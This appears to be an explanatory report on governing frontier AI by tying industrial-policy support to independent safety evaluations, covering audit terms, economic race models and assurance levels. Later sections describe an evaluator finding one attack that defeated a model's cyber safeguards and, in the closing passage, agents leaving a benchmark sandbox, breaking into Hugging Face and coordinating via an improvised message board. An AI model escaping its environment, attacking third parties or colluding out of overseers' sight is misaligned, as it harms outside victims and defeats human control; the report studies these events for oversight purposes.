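# Independent AI safety evaluators and industrial policy as tools for governing frontier AI

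## What is proposed, and what problem it is meant to solve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and governments support those companies with contracts, land, electricity, permits, tax relief and computing resources. Governments also worry that the systems might help a criminal mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or act in ways their makers never intended. Under one proposal, an independent body would check how safe a company's systems and practices are, and part of the company's public support or legal duties would depend on the result.

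### Developers, and who checks them

There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A system can therefore lose frontier status without changing, as other systems improve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models more loosely as the most capable foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and serve as the base for many applications. A law needs a more precise test, such as a threshold for computing power or number of users. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, while Brundage and colleagues prefer to use capability because it is more closely related to risk.

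A developer is a company that trains a frontier system from scratch or extends one enough that it can do substantially more. A bank that uses another company's model to run a chatbot on its website is not a developer. The proposal focuses on developers because they control what a system can do, and a fix they make can reach many products built on that system.

Checks on AI systems can be first-, second- or third-party, depending on who carries them out. In a first-party check, a developer tests its own system, and it usually publishes some of the results in a "system card" when it releases the model. A second-party check is done by the customer or someone the customer hires. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. A third-party check is done by someone who belongs to neither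 side. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that no frontier company should own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that payment should not depend on the findings. According to Brundage and colleagues, insiders have access but lack credibility, while outsiders tend to have credibility but lack access. Much of the argument over the proposal is about whether anyone can have both.

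Press coverage often confuses four terms for checking. An *evaluation* tests what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, the nonprofit SecureBio tested what OpenAI's Astra model could do in biology before its public release. An *audit* checks whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard, and may rely on confidential evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that full frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But they count a review by the evaluator METR, which examined Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

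*Certification* is a formal statement that a product or company has met a standard. For example, manufacturers of consumer goods pay Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify their products because buyers may avoid goods without a trusted mark. *Accreditation* is formal approval of an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, overseen by a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

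An evaluation on its own has no pass mark, so it can find something alarming without anyone failing. A government that wants to make a grant or contract conditional on the result needs an audit or a certificate, both of which require a standard.

### Industrial policy and conditionality

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define industrial policies as those that explicitly aim to transform the structure of economic activity in pursuit of a public goal, such as growth, cleaner energy, good jobs or national security. These policies are distinctive because the government chooses to promote some activities and, usually without saying so, not others. Besides subsidies, the obvious tool, Juhász and colleagues include import protection, exemptions from particular regulations, and public provision of things a sector needs, such as land or training.

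For AI the list is long. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), governments use direct investment, tax credits, public purchasing, subsidised computing and access to government data. CIGI's *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* (2025) adds recent national plans, among them a United States executive order of January 2025 on large data centres and clean energy, and Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The forms of support that matter most for the proposal are:

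- government contracts for AI products;
- public land, electricity and grid connections for data centres;
- faster permits;
- grants, loans, equity investments and tax relief;
- computing resources and public data;
- relief from regulation.

The AI Now Institute asks why governments should put supporting AI ahead of school lunches or home healthcare, and warns that support so far has mostly entrenched a few large companies. Readers persuaded by this objection will want less support for AI, whatever conditions are attached and whoever checks the recipients.

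The proposal uses one part of industrial policy, conditionality. Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, describe a deal in which a government gives a firm some benefit and the firm changes its behaviour towards a public goal in return. A condition asks for something that the benefit does not itself encourage and that the firm might well regard as a cost, such as training workers or cutting emissions. Increasing exports in return for an export subsidy would not count, because the subsidy already encourages exports. South Korea and Taiwan tied cheap credit and tax incentives to export targets in the 1960s. More recently, the United States barred firms that took money under the CHIPS Act, its 2022 law on semiconductor subsidies, from materially expanding chip production in "countries of concern", an example that Pamilih singles out in a commentary on the paper.

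A safety requirement fits this definition well. Cheap electricity for a data centre gives a developer no reason to test its models more thoroughly, and testing takes time and staff. Mazzucato and Rodrik also distinguish conditions a firm must meet before it receives the benefit from conditions on what it does afterwards. The second kind looks hard to avoid for AI, because developers keep altering their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If a system were checked only when the developer applied, it might have changed by the time the money arrived.

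Someone then has to decide whether the firm has complied. Mazzucato and Rodrik's classification therefore covers whether there is a measurable criterion and who does the assessing. A customs office can count exports to check whether a firm has met its target, but there is nothing comparable to count for the safety of an AI system, so an independent evaluator would assess it.

### Three problems

Outsiders cannot see how safe an AI system is. Developers publish reports, but Brundage and colleagues note that these rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of how a model's safeguards work would help people defeat them. Few buyers could interpret the technical detail anyway. A careful company and a careless one can therefore make the same claims, and the careless one can do so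 at lower cost. Economists call the result adverse selection, in which higher quality stops being profitable because buyers cannot recognize it. There is some evidence that outside checks help. The British and American government institutes found safety issues in models before release, and the developers fixed them. Those tests were voluntary, however, so they are weak evidence of how an unwilling developer would fare.

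**Developers do not bear the full cost of a disaster.** Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the company behind it is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A $3 billion precaution that removed the risk would leave society $7 billion better off on average, but shareholders at least $2 billion worse off. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, see this pattern in the industry's budgets, writing that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. The incentive problem does not depend on that ratio, which is weak evidence on its own because nobody knows what the right ratio would be and companies can dispute what counts as safety work.

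A safety failure at one firm can also harm its competitors. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, public distrust spread to firms that had done nothing wrong. Safety work therefore produces benefits that the firm paying for it cannot collect. Juhász and colleagues give such benefits, known as positive externalities, as their first justification for industrial policy.

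**Competition puts the first developer or country to spend on safety at a disadvantage.** A developer that delays a release for another month of tests gives its competitors an extra month. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditing will always cost something, so if only the responsible companies submit to it, they fall behind while the companies with the weakest safety practices go unexamined. Countries face the same problem. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe American policymakers as caught between regulating AI, which might let China gain an advantage, and developing it so fast that they cause an accident.

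A White House official told Curi in an interview that if the companies find the situation so dire, they can throttle their own models. They can, but when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged a slowdown in September 2026, he addressed the whole industry and asked for outside evaluators to verify it, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* One would expect this from a company that feared slowing down alone, but it is imperfect evidence of that fear, since any company near the front also gains when its rivals slow down.

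### From standard to consequence

The proposed arrangement has five parts, in sequence: a standard, access, an examination, a finding and a consequence. Suppose a developer applies for public land and a grid connection for a new data centre. The government requires the developer to meet a standard, such as a set of protections against theft of its models. The developer gives an accredited evaluator access to its security systems, records and staff. The evaluator examines them, perhaps by trying to break in, and reports its finding. The project goes ahead if the protections meet the standard; otherwise, the government withholds the grid connection until the developer has fixed them.

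A fault in an early step of the assessment process undermines every later step. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. In frontier AI, the last step is often missing. When an evaluator publishes a worrying report, the developer may or may not act on it.

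Industrial policy can attach a consequence to the result of an examination, and parts of this idea have already been proposed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing, with stronger requirements for health and defence. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would use the tax code to give a credit for safety research, reward customers who buy secure products, and take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. Fines, a bar on release or more expensive insurance could also serve as the consequence. Some consequence is needed because the examination addresses the first of the three problems, what outsiders cannot see, but does not itself change what is profitable for a developer.

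One alternative is government inspection, in which officials would examine the systems and perhaps approve each one before release. Another is to rely on liability alone, so that companies could build what they like but courts would make them pay for any harm. Under self-regulation, which the White House preferred in September 2026 according to Curi, companies would agree on rules and police themselves. Some people want no special rules for AI, because they think ordinary law is enough or fear that anything more would slow the country down against its rivals.

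These alternatives overlap with the proposal more than their names suggest. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors mainly because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, but they leave baseline standards and enforcement to the state. Liability could also operate alongside the proposal, but it may not be enough by itself because a court cannot collect more than a company has, as the $10 trillion example shows.

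### The organisations, and why 2026

Seven organisations recur in this field:

- **METR** (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and investigates incidents.
- **Apollo Research** looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- **Transluce** is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave and reviews developers' own tests.
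- **SecureBio** is a nonprofit that assesses what models can do in biology.
- **AVERI**, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits of AI companies should run.
- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI systems for the United States government and was formerly the US AI Safety Institute.
- **UK AISI**, the AI Security Institute, does the same for the British government.

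*Frontier AI Auditing*, which makes the fullest case for private auditing, has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI. These organisations might do the auditing themselves, so the paper's doubts about government auditors deserve extra scrutiny.

Outside evaluators became central to policy in 2026 because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and no legislature seemed likely to act soon. By September the heads of several AI companies were calling for evaluators to work inside their firms, while Curi found a general consensus that swift action from Washington was unlikely. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) recounts that on 29 September executives of six companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety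 agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited that pledge in November when it signed up its first four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company whose researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training.

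## Why support tied to a safety check could work better than support alone

If a government gives every AI developer cheaper computing power without conditions, the developers might spend the savings on safety or on getting ahead of each other. Using an economic model, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) that cheaper computing power can make a disaster more or less likely, depending mainly on how much harder systems become to make safe as they become more capable. Governments do not know how much harder that is for frontier AI, so they have good reason to look for a form of support that does not depend on guessing correctly.

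### A race for a prize

In the model, firms compete to develop a new AI system. Each buys computing power, or compute, at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). They all choose at once, and each knows the others' circumstances. A firm's performance is

p = B · Xₚ^β

where B is the firm's productivity and β is how fast performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. The firm's safety is

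s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

where A and α play the same part for safety as B and β do for performance. The last term, with the exponent θ (theta), drives most of the results. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe, so a firm that improves performance must buy more safety compute just to stay as safe as it was. Jensen and colleagues use θ to represent the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an otherwise equal unsafe one. θ can be low or even negative if customers only want safe products. They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless the cars both drove well and rarely crashed.

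A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

qᵢ = pᵢ / (the sum of every firm's p)

A firm twice as capable as its only rival therefore wins two times in three.

Jensen and colleagues express safety as odds. If s is 4, the odds are 4 to 1 that the firm does not cause a disaster, which is a probability of s/(1 + s), or 80%. In their base case any firm can cause one, including a firm that loses the race, so the probability that nobody does is

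σ = s₁/(1 + s₁) × s₂/(1 + s₂) × …

For two firms at 80% each, σ is 64%. Some of the results change in a version where only the winner can cause a disaster.

Finally, each firm's expected payoff is

uᵢ = σqᵢ − (1 − σ)dᵢ − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

The firm receives a prize worth 1 if it wins and no disaster happens. It loses d if there is a disaster, whoever caused it, and it pays for its compute whatever the outcome. This payoff does not include harm to the public. A firm that moves compute from safety to performance gets the whole benefit of its better chance of winning, while its rivals and everyone else share the extra danger.

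Jensen and colleagues could not solve these equations with algebra, so they wrote a program that adjusts each firm's choices in response to the others' until no firm can do better by changing its own (a Nash equilibrium). They checked each claim at many combinations of values. The claims are therefore well tested within the model but not proven mathematically.

### When cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely

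Suppose the firms are identical and all pay the same price. Making compute dearer then raises the probability of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If θ is below that, cheaper compute is safer. (The paper's introduction words this condition the wrong way round, but the formal claim and the derivation agree.)

The reason is that scaling up a firm can make it safer or less safe, depending on θ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1, and the firm buys four times as much compute for both safety and performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 4^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, the multiplier is 0.71, and a firm that started with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 74%. If θ is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.41, and the firm rises to 85%.

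This calculation covers returns to scale, not equilibrium. A firm facing a lower price would also reconsider how to divide its compute, and it could keep its odds steady by shifting the balance towards safety. But with θ at 1.5, a firm that quadrupled its performance compute would need eight times the safety compute, and the equilibrium results indicate that competing firms do not shift far enough.

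Jensen and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may be a case where cheaper compute might help. They cite experiments from 2022 in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. I would not base a subsidy on this evidence, and their hedging suggests that they wouldn't either.

Refusing to write something offensive is much easier than staying under human control. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know far less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance scales with it.

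*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to work on both safety and speed. A government offering unconditional support would therefore need to know either θ or the critical number of firms, or both.

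### Backing a single firm

The government could instead subsidise only one firm. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, provided that firms lose something in a disaster (d is above zero). The favoured firm gets so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, and it can then put its cheap compute into safety.

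Unless θ is low, a moderate subsidy that cuts one firm's price makes a disaster more likely, and only much deeper cuts make it less likely. The result also holds only if the prize is fixed. A firm that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake would keep spending on performance even without a rival. A government following this advice would also create a near-monopoly, and the model leaves out what that would cost customers.

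With less money to spend, the government has to choose which firm to subsidise. Suppose one firm is more productive (has a higher B). If any firm can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive firm is worse than subsidising its rival when θ is low, and better when θ is high enough. At low θ both firms are willing to work on safety, but a wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners. At high θ both are reluctant to work on safety, and a longer lead relieves some of the pressure on the stronger one. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the more productive firm is the better choice whenever θ is above −1. These comparisons assume the government subsidises one of the firms. In the paper's example, where one firm is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of compute, the safest policy at high θ is to subsidise neither.

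Subsidising the more cautious firm can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues test two meanings of caution, one of which is that a firm believes safety is hard to achieve (it thinks A is low). If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is far easier, subsidising the cautious firm is better, whatever the values of the other parameters. If the disagreement is smaller, subsidising the rival may be safer. If any firm can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious firm is no longer guaranteed to be better.

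A firm might also be cautious because it expects to lose more in a disaster (a higher d). For many parameter values, it is then better to subsidise the less cautious firm, because a careless firm that falls behind gives up more safety to catch up than a cautious one would. Jensen's post on the same model, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, reports this result even when the cautious firm is also better at safety work, and calls it counterintuitive. Jensen suggests it arises because a losing firm in the base model can still cause a disaster, so the careless rival remains dangerous however far behind it is.

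A government that gave cheap compute to the developer with the best reputation for safety could make a disaster more likely, even if the developer deserved that reputation.

### Paying for safety instead of compute

Jensen describes later work with the same co-authors in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*. They compare three things a government or other outsider could do:

- subsidise compute that firms may use only for safety research;
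- subsidise firms that can certify they will meet a threshold level of safety;
- penalise firms that fail to meet the threshold.

Jensen reports that all three, roughly speaking, promote safety better than compute subsidies that firms can use as they like. Certification subsidies and penalties can also be significantly more effective than safety-only subsidies, in both cost and the amount of safety they produce. Jensen offers the full paper on request. Until more people have examined its assumptions, this ranking deserves less weight than the 2023 results.

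Safety-only subsidies may run into trouble in practice because somebody has to decide what counts as safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that outsiders can detect how much compute a company has more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research, and that real safety research can also make systems more capable. A developer might relabel work it was going to do anyway, or accept free safety compute and buy less of its own. Tax credits, which AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends to reward safety without mandates, would have the same problem if they paid for spending rather than results.

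With a certification subsidy, a third party audits each firm's spending plans. If the plans would meet the threshold, the firm gets a discount on all its compute, including the part it uses for performance. Any firm can qualify, and eligibility depends on how safe the firm will be after receiving the subsidy. Jensen stresses that this is different from picking out the safer firms and helping them. A careful firm cannot take the discount and then become careless, and its rivals can also qualify, which gives them a better option than recklessness.

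*Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024), published by the European economic research institute ZEW, recommends a similar approach in which the EU would announce payments in advance for specific safety milestones and pay developers who reach them. This has the advantage of rewarding an achievement instead of a plan, though somebody still has to confirm that the developer has reached the milestone.

Firms might even agree to penalties. Jensen compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm would prefer that all play safe, but each is tempted to defect while the others play safe. A penalty can remove that temptation, and some firms might want a severe one because it would also restrain their competitors.

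### An evaluator that makes mistakes

A real evaluator will sometimes pass an unsafe firm or fail a safe one. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Jensen and colleagues. Suppose a safe firm passes with probability a and an unsafe firm with probability b. A firm that passes receives a subsidy S, and making its system safe costs c. A safe firm can expect aS − c, and an unsafe one bS. The firm chooses safety only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

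S(a − b) ≥ c

Suppose the subsidy is 300, safety costs 200, and a safe firm passes the check with probability 0.95. If an unsafe firm passes with probability 0.2, being safe raises the expected subsidy by 225, which is more than safety costs, so the firm does better by being safe. If an unsafe firm passes with probability 0.5, being safe raises the expected subsidy by only 135, so the firm does better by staying unsafe.

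Suppose the subsidy is replaced with a penalty of 300 for failing. A safe firm fails 5% of the time, so it expects to lose 15 in penalties on top of the 200 it spent. An unsafe firm expects to lose 240 or 150, depending on b.

| | Safe firm's expected payoff | Unsafe firm's expected payoff | Gain from choosing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 300, b = 0.2 | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| Subsidy of 300, b = 0.5 | 85 | 150 | −65 |
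| Penalty of 300, b = 0.2 | −215 | −240 | 25 |
| Penalty of 300, b = 0.5 | −215 | −150 | −65 |

The last column is the same for the subsidy and the penalty, so they give the same incentive at the margin. Under the subsidy, the public pays the cost of safety and somewhat more, while under the penalty the firm bears that cost. The penalty saves public money, but it needs legal force because a developer would refuse a voluntary scheme that left it 215 worse off. A government can also combine a subsidy of 150 for passing with a penalty of 150 for failing, which gives the same incentive as 300 of either.

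Support without a safety check is equivalent to support with a check that every firm passes. The probability that a safe firm passes, a, and the probability that an unsafe firm passes, b, are then both 1, so a − b is zero and no amount of money gives a firm a reason to choose safety. An evaluator whose verdicts were unrelated to safety would create no incentive either, even if it failed half the firms it saw. This is the simplest argument for tying support to a check, but the incentive depends on how well the check distinguishes safe firms from unsafe ones.

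With these numbers, the scheme fails once an unsafe firm's chance of passing, b, exceeds about 0.28. A government could make up for a poor evaluator by paying a larger subsidy, but at b = 0.5 it would need to pay about 444, and more money would also go to the unsafe firms that passed. If the subsidy took the form of cheaper compute and θ was high, those firms might become more dangerous than they would have been without the scheme. Letting a firm try several evaluators until one passes it would raise b further.

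The cost c includes staff, tests and the risk of falling behind faster rivals, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes. For a leading developer, falling behind could be the largest part of c, but some of that loss may be avoidable. In Jensen and colleagues' model, firms divide the compute they buy only between safety and performance. Gan adds a third use, serving customers. A developer that moves compute from customers to safety loses some business, but it can keep its research on schedule and avoid falling behind.

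### Models that complicate the case

A check can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for uses such as medical screening. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. In the paper's simplest example, where the revenue is split equally and there is no regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist then raises it to 0.50.

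Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. The developer can now invest nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference, and final safety falls to 0.49. By the same equations, the developer's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost zero. A lower floor can do more harm. At 0.38, the developer still does better by investing nothing, and final safety drops to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor of this kind exists however the two companies divide the revenue, so long as each gets a share and costs rise with the square of effort.

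Safety requirements on both the developer and the specialist can help everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles and, with an equal split, both payoffs rise from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without these requirements, each company wants the other to do more but cannot hold it to a promise. Tied support is risky when a government buys an adapted AI product and checks only the contractor selling it. Checking the developer avoids this risk and, in one numerical example, raises safety slightly even when nobody checks the specialists.

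*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. In this model, a minimum standard on either the provider or the firms never lowers overall safety investment, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. The firms pay when the system makes mistakes, so they have a reason to invest in safety, and competition generally pushes them to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not capture all the benefit its safety work brings to the firms.

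Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before the developer does any safety work, so the developer can cut back without renegotiating. In Tsoy's, the provider invests before it bargains, so if it skimps, it has a worse product to bargain with.

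Tsoy's results on penalties and subsidies resemble the calculation above. Fines and audits raise safety investment without extra public funds but reduce profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, at public expense. However, Tsoy considers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, not catastrophic risk, and assumes that more safety investment never makes a system less useful. That last assumption removes the trade-off that makes subsidies dangerous in Jensen and colleagues' model.

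Penalties can also discourage development that is worth the risk. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategy is most successful. Unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If they move 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Above 78%, developers choose safety without encouragement. Between 33% and 78%, they drift towards unsafe development, even though they would be better off if everyone was safe. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk to them as a group.

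When risk is moderate, punishing unsafe developers usually works at least as well as rewarding safe ones. When risk is low, effective punishment discourages useful risk-taking, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties may work better once it is known to be high.

That gives some support for starting with subsidies, but less than it appears. Jensen and colleagues cite the work as a study of government taxes and subsidies, but in the model, rival developers slow down or speed up one another and lose some of their own speed by doing so. A disaster in the model also hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it hurt the public too, as the disasters that worry governments would, fast and unsafe development would be worthwhile in a smaller range of cases, so penalties would do less harm by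 discouraging it.

Developers can also pass a safety check and still race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers that choose how much compute to devote to capability research. When the share that each must spend on safety rises from 5% to 25%, they raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 54%, but a common limit on research brings it down to about 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but doesn't limit developers' speed.

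The percentages come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan's developers also get no benefit from serving customers, so they lose nothing by moving that compute into research. Real companies need the revenue and would probably speed up less. Even so, a government that rewards safety with cheap compute should expect developers to use some of it to race, unless the conditions also cover speed.

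### What the models leave out

In Jensen and colleagues' model, firms choose once, with full knowledge of each other, and cannot enter or leave the race. Real developers watch their rivals and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, and examines when they could slow to a safe pace without government involvement. Faster progress on safety does not by itself eliminate the outcome in which both race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that some firms may prefer to wait and learn from a rival's release. Safety puts such firms at only a small competitive disadvantage, so a modest subsidy might be enough.

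Jensen and colleagues' model also assumes that firms buy only compute, but discounted chips would not solve a developer's shortage of safety researchers. The model leaves out foreign competitors that the government can neither subsidise nor penalise, although officials often give such competitors as the reason for supporting AI.

The most optimistic assumptions in the models of regulation are about enforcement. Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for anyone who misses the standard, and Tsoy assumes a perfect audit. In the calculation above, that amounts to setting a at 1 and b at 0, so any subsidy or penalty at least as large as the cost of safety would be enough.

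## What evaluators can establish, and how firmly

The perfect audit that Tsoy assumes does not exist. An evaluator can often show that an AI system can do something dangerous, because one clear success proves it. Showing that a system can't or won't do it is much harder, but certifying a system as safe usually means claiming this.

### Capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and practices

Evaluators examine a system's capabilities by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. METR, for example, estimates a system's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the system completes half the time. In January METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. The conclusion is about what the system can do with the tools and computing budget the evaluator allowed.

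Behaviour means what a system tends to do when it has a choice. The evaluator sets up situations in which lying or breaking a rule would help the system, then reads the record of its actions. Some developers also share the system's chain of thought, the text it produces as it works through a problem. The evaluator learns how often the system misbehaves in the situations the evaluator thought to try.

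Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocks that a developer puts around a model. The evaluator attacks them as a criminal might and reports how much skill and effort it took to get past them. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, describes a test of GPT-5.5 in which UK AISI's experts found a single attack that produced prohibited cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

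Assessing a company's practices requires a different kind of evidence. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors read release checklists, records of decisions and logs of concerns raised by staff, then interview staff to check whether decisions follow the written policy. The auditor can then say whether the company does what it claims. At the end of 2025, few outside assessments covered company practices, and most concentrated on models' capabilities and, increasingly, their behaviour.

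### Checking the developer's work or testing afresh

An evaluator can examine any of these by reviewing the developer's own work or by doing new work from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions that outsiders perform for the AI developers who belong to the Forum.

The first is confirmation, in which the assessor checks the developer's tests and the conclusions it drew from them. The assessor can rerun the tests, especially where a result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. This can expose mistakes in the original run, but it is expensive, and models do not give the same answer every time. The assessor can also review the tests' design. Without running anything, a reviewer might notice that a biology test measures general knowledge of microbes when the developer claims it measures the ability to make a weapon. However, a design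 review will miss errors that appear only during a run. The Forum's third way is a holistic review, which follows the developer's argument from the evidence to the release decision and looks for weak steps and unstated assumptions.

OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be highly capable in biology or cyberattacks. Testing this took a lot of computing power, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results instead of repeating the work.

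In a robustness assessment, the assessor runs a new evaluation with methods of its own choosing, so it can find dangers the developer never tested for, which rerunning the developer's tests cannot do. The last function, supplementation, means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. The Frontier Model Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims, so a government should not count it as an independent check just because an outside organisation did the work.

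### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far people can rely on an audit. The fourth column below is an inference from what each level leaves unchecked.

| Level | Time | Evidence | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of one system, its chain of thought, some internal information | The company's account of its training and organisation; that the tested system matches the one in use | Achievable, with early pilots |
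| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, computing records, past incidents, interviews across the company | That staff and records are honest | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any concern | That the company has not hidden a deception well enough to survive this access | Not yet feasible |
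| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Very little, since the audit is designed to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

At the first two levels, evaluators can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Most evaluators were working well below it, with the same access as any customer.

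An audit can also be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer runs many systems at once, including research models and versions for particular customers, and the auditor may have seen only the safest. The tested system may change when the developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter. Combining safe components may produce an unsafe system. A company might also safeguard its public product well but leave its stored model weights poorly secured, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit should cover the whole company, not just test a model before its release.

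### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. Some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the incident, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account.

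METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and the origins of the behaviour in training. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credit on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that any removals important to the conclusions are disclosed there.

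The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. OpenAI soon added about 200 more and a full copy of a message board the agents had improvised. After the second visit, METR estimated that these transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack, and OpenAI's check put the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then ran a broader search that brought the total to about 1,300. To test whether these were complete, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random. It traced 93 of them to the exact actions that had produced them and six more to the likely agent.

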